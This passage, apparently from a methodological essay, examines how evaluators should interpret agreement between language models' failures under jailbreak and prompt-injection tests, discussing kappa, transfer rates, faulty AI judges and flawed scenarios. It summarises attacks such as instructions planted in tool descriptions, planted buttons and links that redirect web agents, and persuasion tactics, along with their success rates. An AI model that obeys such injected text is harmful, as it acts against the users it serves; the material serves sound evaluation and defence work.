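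The teacher did not change, so the improvement must come from a change in the set of prompts that break the student. The student may have picked up the teacher's weaknesses. But the added refusals may also have made the student harder to break, so that only the strongest prompts still worked on it, and those would do better against any model. Trying the same prompts on a third, unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

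Even if the student picked up the teacher's weaknesses, similar representations may not be the reason. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success of transferred prompts followed a different pattern. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model can pick up weaknesses by learning from another model's ordinary answers than that similar representations explain why this happens.

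Fine-tuned models also seem to inherit weaknesses from their base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a program that uses the internal representations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks will work on a fine-tuned version of it. The predictions were right about 75% of the time on a version that wasn't used to build the program. Whether 75% is good depends on how often jailbreaks transfer, because always guessing the more common outcome would be right at least half the time.

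### Shared errors on ordinary questions

Researchers have much more data on how models agree on ordinary questions than on attacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If the models had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time on the HELM leaderboard and 13% of the time on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The actual averages were 60% across 71 models on HELM and 42% across 349 models on Hugging Face.

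Ordinary kappa would not detect this, because it treats all wrong answers alike. The nearest equivalent for attacks would be to record what each model did when it failed. The random baseline also somewhat exaggerates the connection between models, because nearly all of them tend to pick certain wrong options.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predict higher agreement. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy added about 13.5. Whether shared origin or accuracy was the stronger predictor therefore depended on the dataset.

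Faulty answer keys may partly explain why accurate models share so many errors. If the key to a question is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the leaderboard will count each of those answers as an error.

Models from different developers may also share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An evaluator who picked one model from each company would have treated these two as independent.

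Such connections may be detectable from the way models write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They estimated how much two models' answers have in common from how well a compression program could shorten them together, then removed the part explained by character frequencies. They compared the result with the models' shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

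Models whose answers differed more in this way shared fewer errors. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The relationship is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. It can help an evaluator choose a varied panel, but the study is observational, so it can't show why two models fail together.

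Tieman and Markou call their measure of shared errors kappa, but it differs from Cohen's. It leaves out questions that both models answer correctly and counts only identical wrong answers as agreement. Its chance level depends partly on how often other models converge on the same wrong answer to each question, which corrects for tempting wrong answers. However, the formula also uses each model's overall error rate, so differences in difficulty between questions can still raise the result.

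The most direct way to test whether training explains a shared failure is to compare models that differ only in the suspected factor, as Chang and colleagues did with base models and training data. Few evaluators can retrain a commercial model, but they can fine-tune an open one on the suspected data and see whether it starts to fail the same scenarios. Otherwise, they can compare pairs of models known to share the factor with pairs that don't, using the same scaffold and models with similar failure rates.

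### Widespread weaknesses that training can remove

A weakness that comes from training can affect most current models and still be absent from the next one. For example, a model trained to follow instructions, but not to distrust instructions from outsiders, will tend to obey text in a tool's description as if the user had written it. Models from many companies can share this weakness because their training has the same gap. But the protocol doesn't force a model to obey the text, so a developer who closes the gap can remove most of the weakness without changing anything outside the model.

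Shaikh and Montaruli's results fit this explanation. On the same scenarios and in the same frameworks, three newer Claude models failed between 0.4% and 1.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 14.5% for two older ones. But newer models are not always safer. Mistral Large 3 failed 43.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% for Mistral Large 2.

Shaikh and Montaruli think these differences most likely come from how much effort each company puts into safety training. They also point out that the attacks build on published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks. If so, a low failure rate may not carry over to new kinds of attack.

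A weakness like this would look like a property of all language models if the panel included only vulnerable ones. Adding the most resistant model available to the panel is an easy way to check. If that model passes in the same scaffold, the weakness is not inevitable.

The WebMCP attacks that replace a tool are different, because training can't teach a model to detect a replacement that leaves no trace in the model's input. A prediction that a weakness will recur is therefore reliable only for new models that share its cause.

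### The grader

If a grader makes the same mistake on every model, the models will appear to share a weakness. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, compared the verdicts of an AI judge with logs of what agents actually did. The agents worked on software tasks in an isolated test system, and the last step of each task would have sent data to an attacker. There were 30 runs for each combination of attack and model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 90 with each of the other two models. Each cell below gives the success rate according to the judge, then the rate according to the logs:

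| Type of attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cognitive load | 100% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 96% / 0% |
| Action split into steps | 0% / 30% | 77% / 92% | 96% / 98% |
| Both combined | 0% / 13% | 66% / 70% | 81% / 58% |

In the first type of attack, the agents described the malicious script or went through it as a dry run, but never ran it. The judge counted these attacks as successful. An evaluator who relied on the judge would conclude that all three models share a severe weakness, even though none of them sent any data. In the other two types, the judge missed all of Sonnet's real failures.

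Observed agreement doesn't reveal this. For the first type of attack, the judge's verdicts show Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini nearly always failing, with the same outcome about 96% of the time. The logs show that neither model ever fails, so their outcomes match 100% of the time.

A bad grader can also hide agreement between the models. Suppose an evaluator tests GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on equal numbers of scenarios from the first two types, and their failures are unrelated within each type. Kappa would be 0 if calculated from the judge's success rates. It would be 0.90 if calculated from the rates in the logs, because both models resist all the attacks of the first type and fail against nearly all of the second.

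Faulty scoring may also explain some apparently universal failures on ordinary tasks. Saban's collection of 2,664 benchmark tasks includes 836 that were failed by all the leading models used to select hard tasks. Of these, 809 come from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP. MBPP has 500 basic Python programming problems, including 453 that all these models failed. HumanEval, another set of Python problems, has only 4 out of 164 that they all failed. The models can clearly program in Python, so a fault in how the MBPP answers were requested or scored seems much more likely than a shared weakness.

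Keyword matching is especially likely to cause shared errors. In AASTF (2026), which compared two models on 15 scenarios, the grader recorded a failure when a reply repeated part of the attack, even if the model was explaining why it refused. AASTF reports 13 matching outcomes and calls the pattern universal, but its table has 14 matches, which gives a kappa of 0.86. Yet it also rates both models as behaving safely every time. The comparison is too small and inconsistent to support conclusions about the models, but it shows how models that quote an attack while refusing it can appear to share a vulnerability.

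The problem also affects large studies. Gringras found that using keywords to identify refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

To test for a grader effect, the evaluator regrades the stored runs by a different method, which leaves the models' behaviour unchanged. The best evidence, such as network logs or changed files, doesn't depend on what the model wrote. If no such evidence is available, people can grade a sample without knowing which model produced each reply.

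A second AI judge is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because the judge and the model often choose the same wrong answer. A judge related to the models under attack might overlook the same harm in all of them.

The evaluator should also check how well the two graders agree on each kind of scenario. When Gringras had a second model rescore a sample of about 200 answers, kappa with the original scores was 0.79 overall, but 0.95 for truthfulness and only 0.49 for refusals, which are closer to what an attack test needs to grade.

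### Flawed scenarios

Sometimes a test counts a reasonable action as unsafe. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice using the bank details in the supplier's email. The test's author meant the email to be a forgery, but the agent has no records to check it against and no way to contact the supplier. A sensible employee might well make the payment. Most capable models would do the same, and their agreement would reflect the author's mistake.

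Nearly all models tend to fail such a scenario, and capable models tend to fail it more often than weak ones, which may be unable to make the payment. A real weakness can produce this pattern too, so the evaluator has to examine the scenario itself.

Gringras found a related mistake in his own study. The 500 questions he first registered as a test of sycophancy were factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer would have counted as sycophancy even though it only showed a lack of knowledge, so models with the same gaps would have seemed to share a safety problem. Gringras replaced the questions and kept the originals as a comparison without safety content.

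Researchers can check whether a scenario is flawed by writing two versions of it that each add one fact and change nothing else. The first adds a fact that makes the action clearly unsafe, such as a company record with different bank details. The second adds a fact that makes the action clearly acceptable, such as a company record with matching bank details.

| Original scenario | Clearly unsafe version | Clearly acceptable version | Likely explanation |
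|---|---|---|---|
| Models pay | Models refuse | Models pay | The original is ambiguous |
| Models pay | Models pay | Models pay | The models ignore the evidence |
| Models refuse | Models refuse | Models refuse | The models avoid the action altogether |

Even when the first row applies, the original scenario may still be useful for testing how agents act without proof of permission, as Zhao and Lin's cases with missing evidence did, but it needs a different label.

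A few people who know the field should also read each scenario and decide what the agent ought to do, without being told which action counts as unsafe. If they disagree with one another or with the test's author, the scenario needs rewriting. They should finish their review before the evaluator looks at the models' outcomes, because removing scenarios afterwards can distort kappa.

### Choosing a test

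The same table can reflect more than one cause. The grader and the scenarios are worth checking first, because mistakes in them would undermine every other test. Comparing scaffolds usually comes next, since it needs new runs but no new training.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Deciding test | Appropriate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Old and new models fail alike, even when the wording of the attack changes | Keep the model and attack fixed, and add or remove one check in the protocol | Change the protocol |
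| Scaffold | Models agree in the same scaffold but less across different ones | Run every model in every scaffold | Fix the scaffold |
| Shared training | Related models agree most in any scaffold, and some differently trained models resist | Compare models that differ only in the suspected ingredient | Change the training, and limit the damage from outside the model until then |
| Grader | Recorded failures leave no trace in the logs, or follow the style of the reply | Grade the same runs again using logs or people | Correct the grader and rescore the stored runs |
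| Flawed scenario | Capable models and sensible people choose the same "unsafe" action | Add one fact that makes the action clearly unsafe | Rewrite or relabel the scenario |

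## Reading low agreement

A low kappa can mean that each model has its own weaknesses, but random variation, a poor grader and unequal failure rates also lower kappa. Two models can share a weakness even if they rarely fail in the same scenarios.

### Two small models that failed equally often

Failure-First, a project that studies attacks on AI models for robots, gave the same text-only scenarios about robots to two small language models, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B and Qwen3 1.7B. Each model failed 72.4% of the time, but kappa was −0.007. On a separate set of attacks, which demanded answers in a fixed format, kappa was −0.089. In 2026, Failure-First drew the usual conclusion that the two models fail in different scenarios, so testers can't assume an attack found on one model will work on another, and each model needs its own testing.

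Even with low agreement, two models that each fail in 72.4% of the same scenarios must fail together in at least 44.8% of them. Each resists 27.6% of the attacks, so even if they never resist the same one, only one model fails in 55.2% of scenarios and both fail in the remaining 44.8%. Attacks can also transfer when kappa is zero, because those that break one model still break the other at its usual rate, which here is 72.4%.

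Both published agreement figures are below this minimum. Failure-First's *VLA Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Analysis* reports identical verdicts in 10 of 31 scenarios, or 32%, while the summary that gives the kappas reports 43.8% agreement. Agreement is probably this low because the verdicts had more than two categories. Full and partial compliance both count as failures, but if one model complied fully and the other partly, their verdicts didn't match. Half of all valid verdicts were "partial", so this could have happened often.

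The kappa itself supports this explanation. Rearranging the formula gives chance agreement as (observed − κ) / (1 − κ), which is 44% for the robot scenarios. If both models fail more than half the time, chance agreement on yes-or-no outcomes can't be below 50%. So this kappa almost certainly measures agreement on the finer verdicts, and the kappa for failure versus no failure could be quite different. The published results by attack type are compatible with any value from about −0.44 to 0.61 for that second kappa.

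The two agreement figures also seem to come from different samples. Failure-First initially graded four of its seven attack types, and the published counts leave 16 scenarios in those four types with a valid verdict for both models. Seven matches out of 16 is 43.8%. For the fixed-format attacks, Failure-First's *Format-Lock Paradox* lists 30 scenarios, but the grader produced a usable verdict for only 22 of DeepSeek's replies and 19 of Qwen's. So between 11 and 19 scenarios can have a verdict for both models, and within that range only 3 matches out of 16 gives the published agreement of 18.8%.

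With 16 scenarios, kappa's margin of error is about ±0.43 for the robot scenarios and ±0.26 for the fixed-format attacks. We would expect about seven matches by chance for the robot scenarios, which is what Failure-First found. For the fixed-format attacks, we would expect about four, and it found three. Failure-First describes the models as anti-correlated on those attacks, but the difference from chance is only about one match.

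### Which judge graded the runs

Failure-First's *Evaluator as Attack Surface* reports that in an audit of Qwen3 1.7B, one of the project's automated judges, the model gave the correct verdict for only 3 of 20 replies (15%). Random guessing among the five possible verdicts would have been right about 20% of the time. With a sample of 20, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. It chose "partial" in 19 of 33 cases, including some where the model being judged had clearly refused.

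This judge graded about half of the robot runs. For four attack types, Qwen graded DeepSeek's replies and DeepSeek graded Qwen's. For the other three, each model apparently graded its own. The results by attack type give these totals:

| Attack types | DeepSeek's failures | Qwen's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Four types, models grade each other | 13 of 17 (Qwen as judge) | 11 of 17 (DeepSeek as judge) |
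| Three types, models grade themselves | 7 of 11 (DeepSeek as judge) | 10 of 12 (Qwen as judge) |

In both rows, the model with Qwen as its judge failed more often. Overall, Qwen recorded failures in 23 of 29 runs (79%) and DeepSeek in 18 of 28 (64%). This gap could be chance, but we would expect it if Qwen favours "partial". The difference between the judges may also explain why an early gap of 11 points between the models disappeared when Failure-First added the last three attack types, because the judges swapped models at the same time.

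Poor grading alone can produce a kappa near zero. If one model's judge gives verdicts unrelated to the replies, the expected kappa is 0 even if the two models fail in exactly the same scenarios.

Failure-First's *The Evaluation Paradox* argues that the 15% accuracy may not apply to this kind of grading, although the audit tested the judge on the same set of verdicts. The paper also treats the 32% agreement as a sign that the two judges disagreed, which conflicts with the project's conclusion about the models. The data can't show which interpretation is right, because the judge changed whenever the model did, so the two judges never graded the same replies.

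The fixed-format test avoided this problem by using DeepSeek as the judge for both models. But according to Failure-First's *The Evaluation Crisis in Embodied AI Safety*, that judge recorded failures in 12 of 39 runs that involved no attack. It also failed to grade between 27% and 37% of the fixed-format replies.

The data don't show whether the two models fail in the same scenarios. Both models probably fail often, although the exact rates depend on the judges. Failure-First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong* corrected Qwen's verdicts on a different set of 20 runs, and the rate of full compliance rose from 30% to 65%.

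Regrading the robot runs would take little work. *The Benchmark You Cited Might Be Wrong*, from Failure-First, reports that several judges with four billion parameters or more were right on all 20 clear-cut test cases. But partial compliance is harder to judge, and Failure-First found that agreement between graders fell from a kappa of 1.0 on obvious cases to 0.204 on ambiguous ones. With only 31 scenarios and two models, people could grade every reply by hand instead.

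### When one model's failures contain the other's

Two models can also have low agreement despite a shared weakness if one fails much more often than the other. The weaker model may fail in nearly every case where the stronger one does.

The benchmark in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* contains 630 combinations of a web task and an injection. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. The published failure counts and transfer rates are enough to work out the four counts for each pair of models:

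| | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 72 | 71 |
| Only GPT-5 fails | 8 | 9 |
| Only the other model fails | 56 | 202 |
| Neither fails | 494 | 348 |
| Share of GPT-5's failures that the other model shares | 90% | 89% |
| Share of the other model's failures that GPT-5 shares | 56% | 26% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Highest possible kappa | 0.73 | 0.32 |

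Claude and DeepSeek-R1 share almost the same proportion of GPT-5's failures, but GPT-5's kappa is 0.64 with Claude and 0.26 with DeepSeek-R1. The difference comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1's much higher failure rate, which adds 202 disagreements and lowers the maximum possible kappa.

Two models that each failed 273 times would also have a kappa of 0.26 if they shared 158 failures, a transfer rate of 58% in each direction. Each model would then have 115 failures that the other lacked, whereas GPT-5 has only nine that DeepSeek-R1 lacks. Kappa combines the two kinds of disagreement into one number, so an evaluator needs both transfer rates to tell these cases apart.

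Transfer rates also need to be compared with a baseline, which is the model's failure rate on all injections. DeepSeek-R1 fails 43% of all injections and 89% of those that break GPT-5. GPT-5 fails 13% of all injections and 26% of those that break DeepSeek-R1. Both transfer rates are about twice the baseline, so one model's failure on an injection helps predict the other's. The association is equally strong in both directions, even though the raw transfer rates differ widely.

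The same reasoning explains much of the gap between the published average transfer rates, 82.5% for attacks that worked on GPT-5 and 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 failed 273 times, while the other five models each failed between 80 and 192 times. Even if every attack that worked on another model had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, its average transfer rate could not have exceeded 49%. The low average is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek-R1's weaknesses are specific to it.

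The benchmark paper concludes that an attacker could develop attacks on the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones. The table supports this for the kind of attack tested. But nesting alone doesn't show that the models fail for the same reason, because differences in difficulty between injections would also produce it.

Models with nested failures can still have different weaknesses. GPT-5 clicked a planted link 3 times and DeepSeek-R1 did so 82 times, so at least 79 of DeepSeek-R1's 202 unshared failures involved links. Both models have a weakness to buttons, but DeepSeek-R1 may also have a weakness to links that GPT-5 mostly lacks.

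Nesting is less reliable when the weaker model struggles with the task itself. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, and 73.8% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against Maverick, the lowest rate of any model. Maverick may have avoided some attacks by getting stuck before it could click anything.

Random variation also affects transfer rates. The researchers ran the full benchmark once and repeated a sample of 120 tasks three times, but for the repeats they report only that failure rates differed by less than 3%. To judge whether 90% transfer from GPT-5 to Claude is high, we would want to know how often GPT-5 fails a second time on the same injections.

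### The same kind of attack in different words

Two models may share a weakness to one kind of attack but fail on different wordings of it. If each row of the table is a single wording, kappa will then be low despite the shared weakness.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten types of attack, with 20 wordings of each. Models A and B both fail 2 of the 20 wordings for each of the same five types, and resist every wording of the other five types. Each model therefore has ten failures, and they have only one in common:

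| Row | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 1 | 9 | 9 | 181 | 0.05 |
| One attack type (fails at least one wording) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

The bottom row shows that the two models are vulnerable to exactly the same types of attack, although the evaluator could easily conclude from the top row that their weaknesses are separate. If B had failed in five types chosen at random, it would have had a 1 in 252 chance of matching A's five.

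Kappa is low in the top row partly because even the effective types of attack rarely succeed. Suppose two models are vulnerable to the same share *s* of attack types and fail a proportion *r* of the wordings within each one. If they fail independently on wordings of the same type, the expected kappa by wording is

κ = (1 − *s*)*r* / (1 − *sr*).

If half of the attack types are effective, kappa is 0.05 when *r* is 10%, 0.33 when *r* is 50%, and 0.82 when *r* is 90%. The models are vulnerable to the same types in all three cases. Strong models usually resist most wordings, so their kappa by wording tends to be low even if they are vulnerable to the same type of attack.

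Models seem to react differently to wording. Sensitivity to superficial rewording varied substantially between models when Princeton University tested agents on general tasks without attacks.

In the web-agent benchmark, models agreed on one feature of an attack and differed on another. For all six models, buttons accounted for at least 70% of successful injections. Each task used either buttons or links, so differences between the tasks could have caused this. But when the researchers tested 35 matched pairs of injections on a single email task, buttons worked 46% to 66% of the time on three models, and links only 6% to 9%. The most effective kind of persuasion varied between models. Appeals to authority were especially effective on DeepSeek-R1, while claims that other people had already complied and appeals to consistency worked most often on GPT-5.

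Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different fixes. A developer could protect all six models by requiring confirmation before an agent clicks a button that leads to an unfamiliar site. Training a model to distrust appeals to authority would probably help DeepSeek-R1 more than GPT-5.

Broad categories can make agreement look better than it is. If a single row covers all prompt injection, every model that fails any injection gets the same outcome. The any-failure rule makes this worse because one failed run is enough to mark the whole row as failed. In the Failure-First robot test, both models failed at least half of the valid runs for each of the seven attack types, so the rule would make every type a joint failure and leave kappa undefined.

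To reduce this problem, the evaluator should define the types before seeing the outcomes, use the same number of wordings for each, and compare failure rates by type as well as yes-or-no results. The evaluator can then shuffle the type labels among the scenarios many times and count how often the two models' failure rates by type agree as closely as in the real data. The shuffle has to keep each scenario's outcomes for both models together, so that it tests the grouping into types separately from agreement on individual wordings.

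### A diagnosis for low kappa

Before looking for an explanation, the evaluator should check that kappa really is low. The interval for the robot scenarios runs from about −0.44 to 0.43, so the true agreement could be moderate, and the most useful next step would be to test more scenarios. If the interval excludes moderate agreement, these checks can follow in order:

1. Check for saturation. Wedd (2026), in *Failure-First Evaluation of Embodied AI Safety*, tested six small models on 50 attacks hidden in tool definitions, and every model failed between 90% and 100% of the time. He set kappa aside as uninformative and reported that all six models had the same outcome in 68% of scenarios. At these failure rates, six unrelated models would do so in about 67%. The weakness is clearly widespread, but neither kappa nor the 68% can show whether the models resist the same few attacks.

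2. Compare kappa with its ceiling, the highest value possible at the two failure rates. If it is close to the ceiling, the weaker model probably shares most of the stronger model's failures. The evaluator should report the transfer rate in each direction, next to the target model's overall failure rate.

3. Measure rerun agreement. If each model agrees with its own rerun at only 0.20, a kappa of 0.15 between the models is about as high as the evaluator could expect. Repeated runs of each scenario will then give a clearer answer.

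4. Check the grader separately on each model's replies. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that the usual ways of validating AI judges fail to account for differences in writing style between models. A judge that understands one model's refusals but mistakes the other's for compliance will create disagreement. The same judge or team of people should grade both models.

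5. Group the scenarios by type of attack. If the models have similar failure rates by type but disagree on individual wordings, they may share a weakness that each wording triggers unreliably. New wordings of the same attacks can test this, because both models should fail some of them.

6. Consider a model-specific explanation if the disagreement remains. The evaluator can take the scenarios on which the models differed and run both models on them again, several times and with new wordings. Some should keep breaking only A and others only B. If nearly all the differences go in one direction, one model may simply be more resistant.

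Even a difference that remains after all six checks shows only that A has a weakness that B lacks. Other models may share that weakness. In Han's test, DeepSeek and MiniMax both relied on a planted memory that GLM usually ignored, so an evaluator who had compared only DeepSeek with GLM might have called the weakness specific to DeepSeek.
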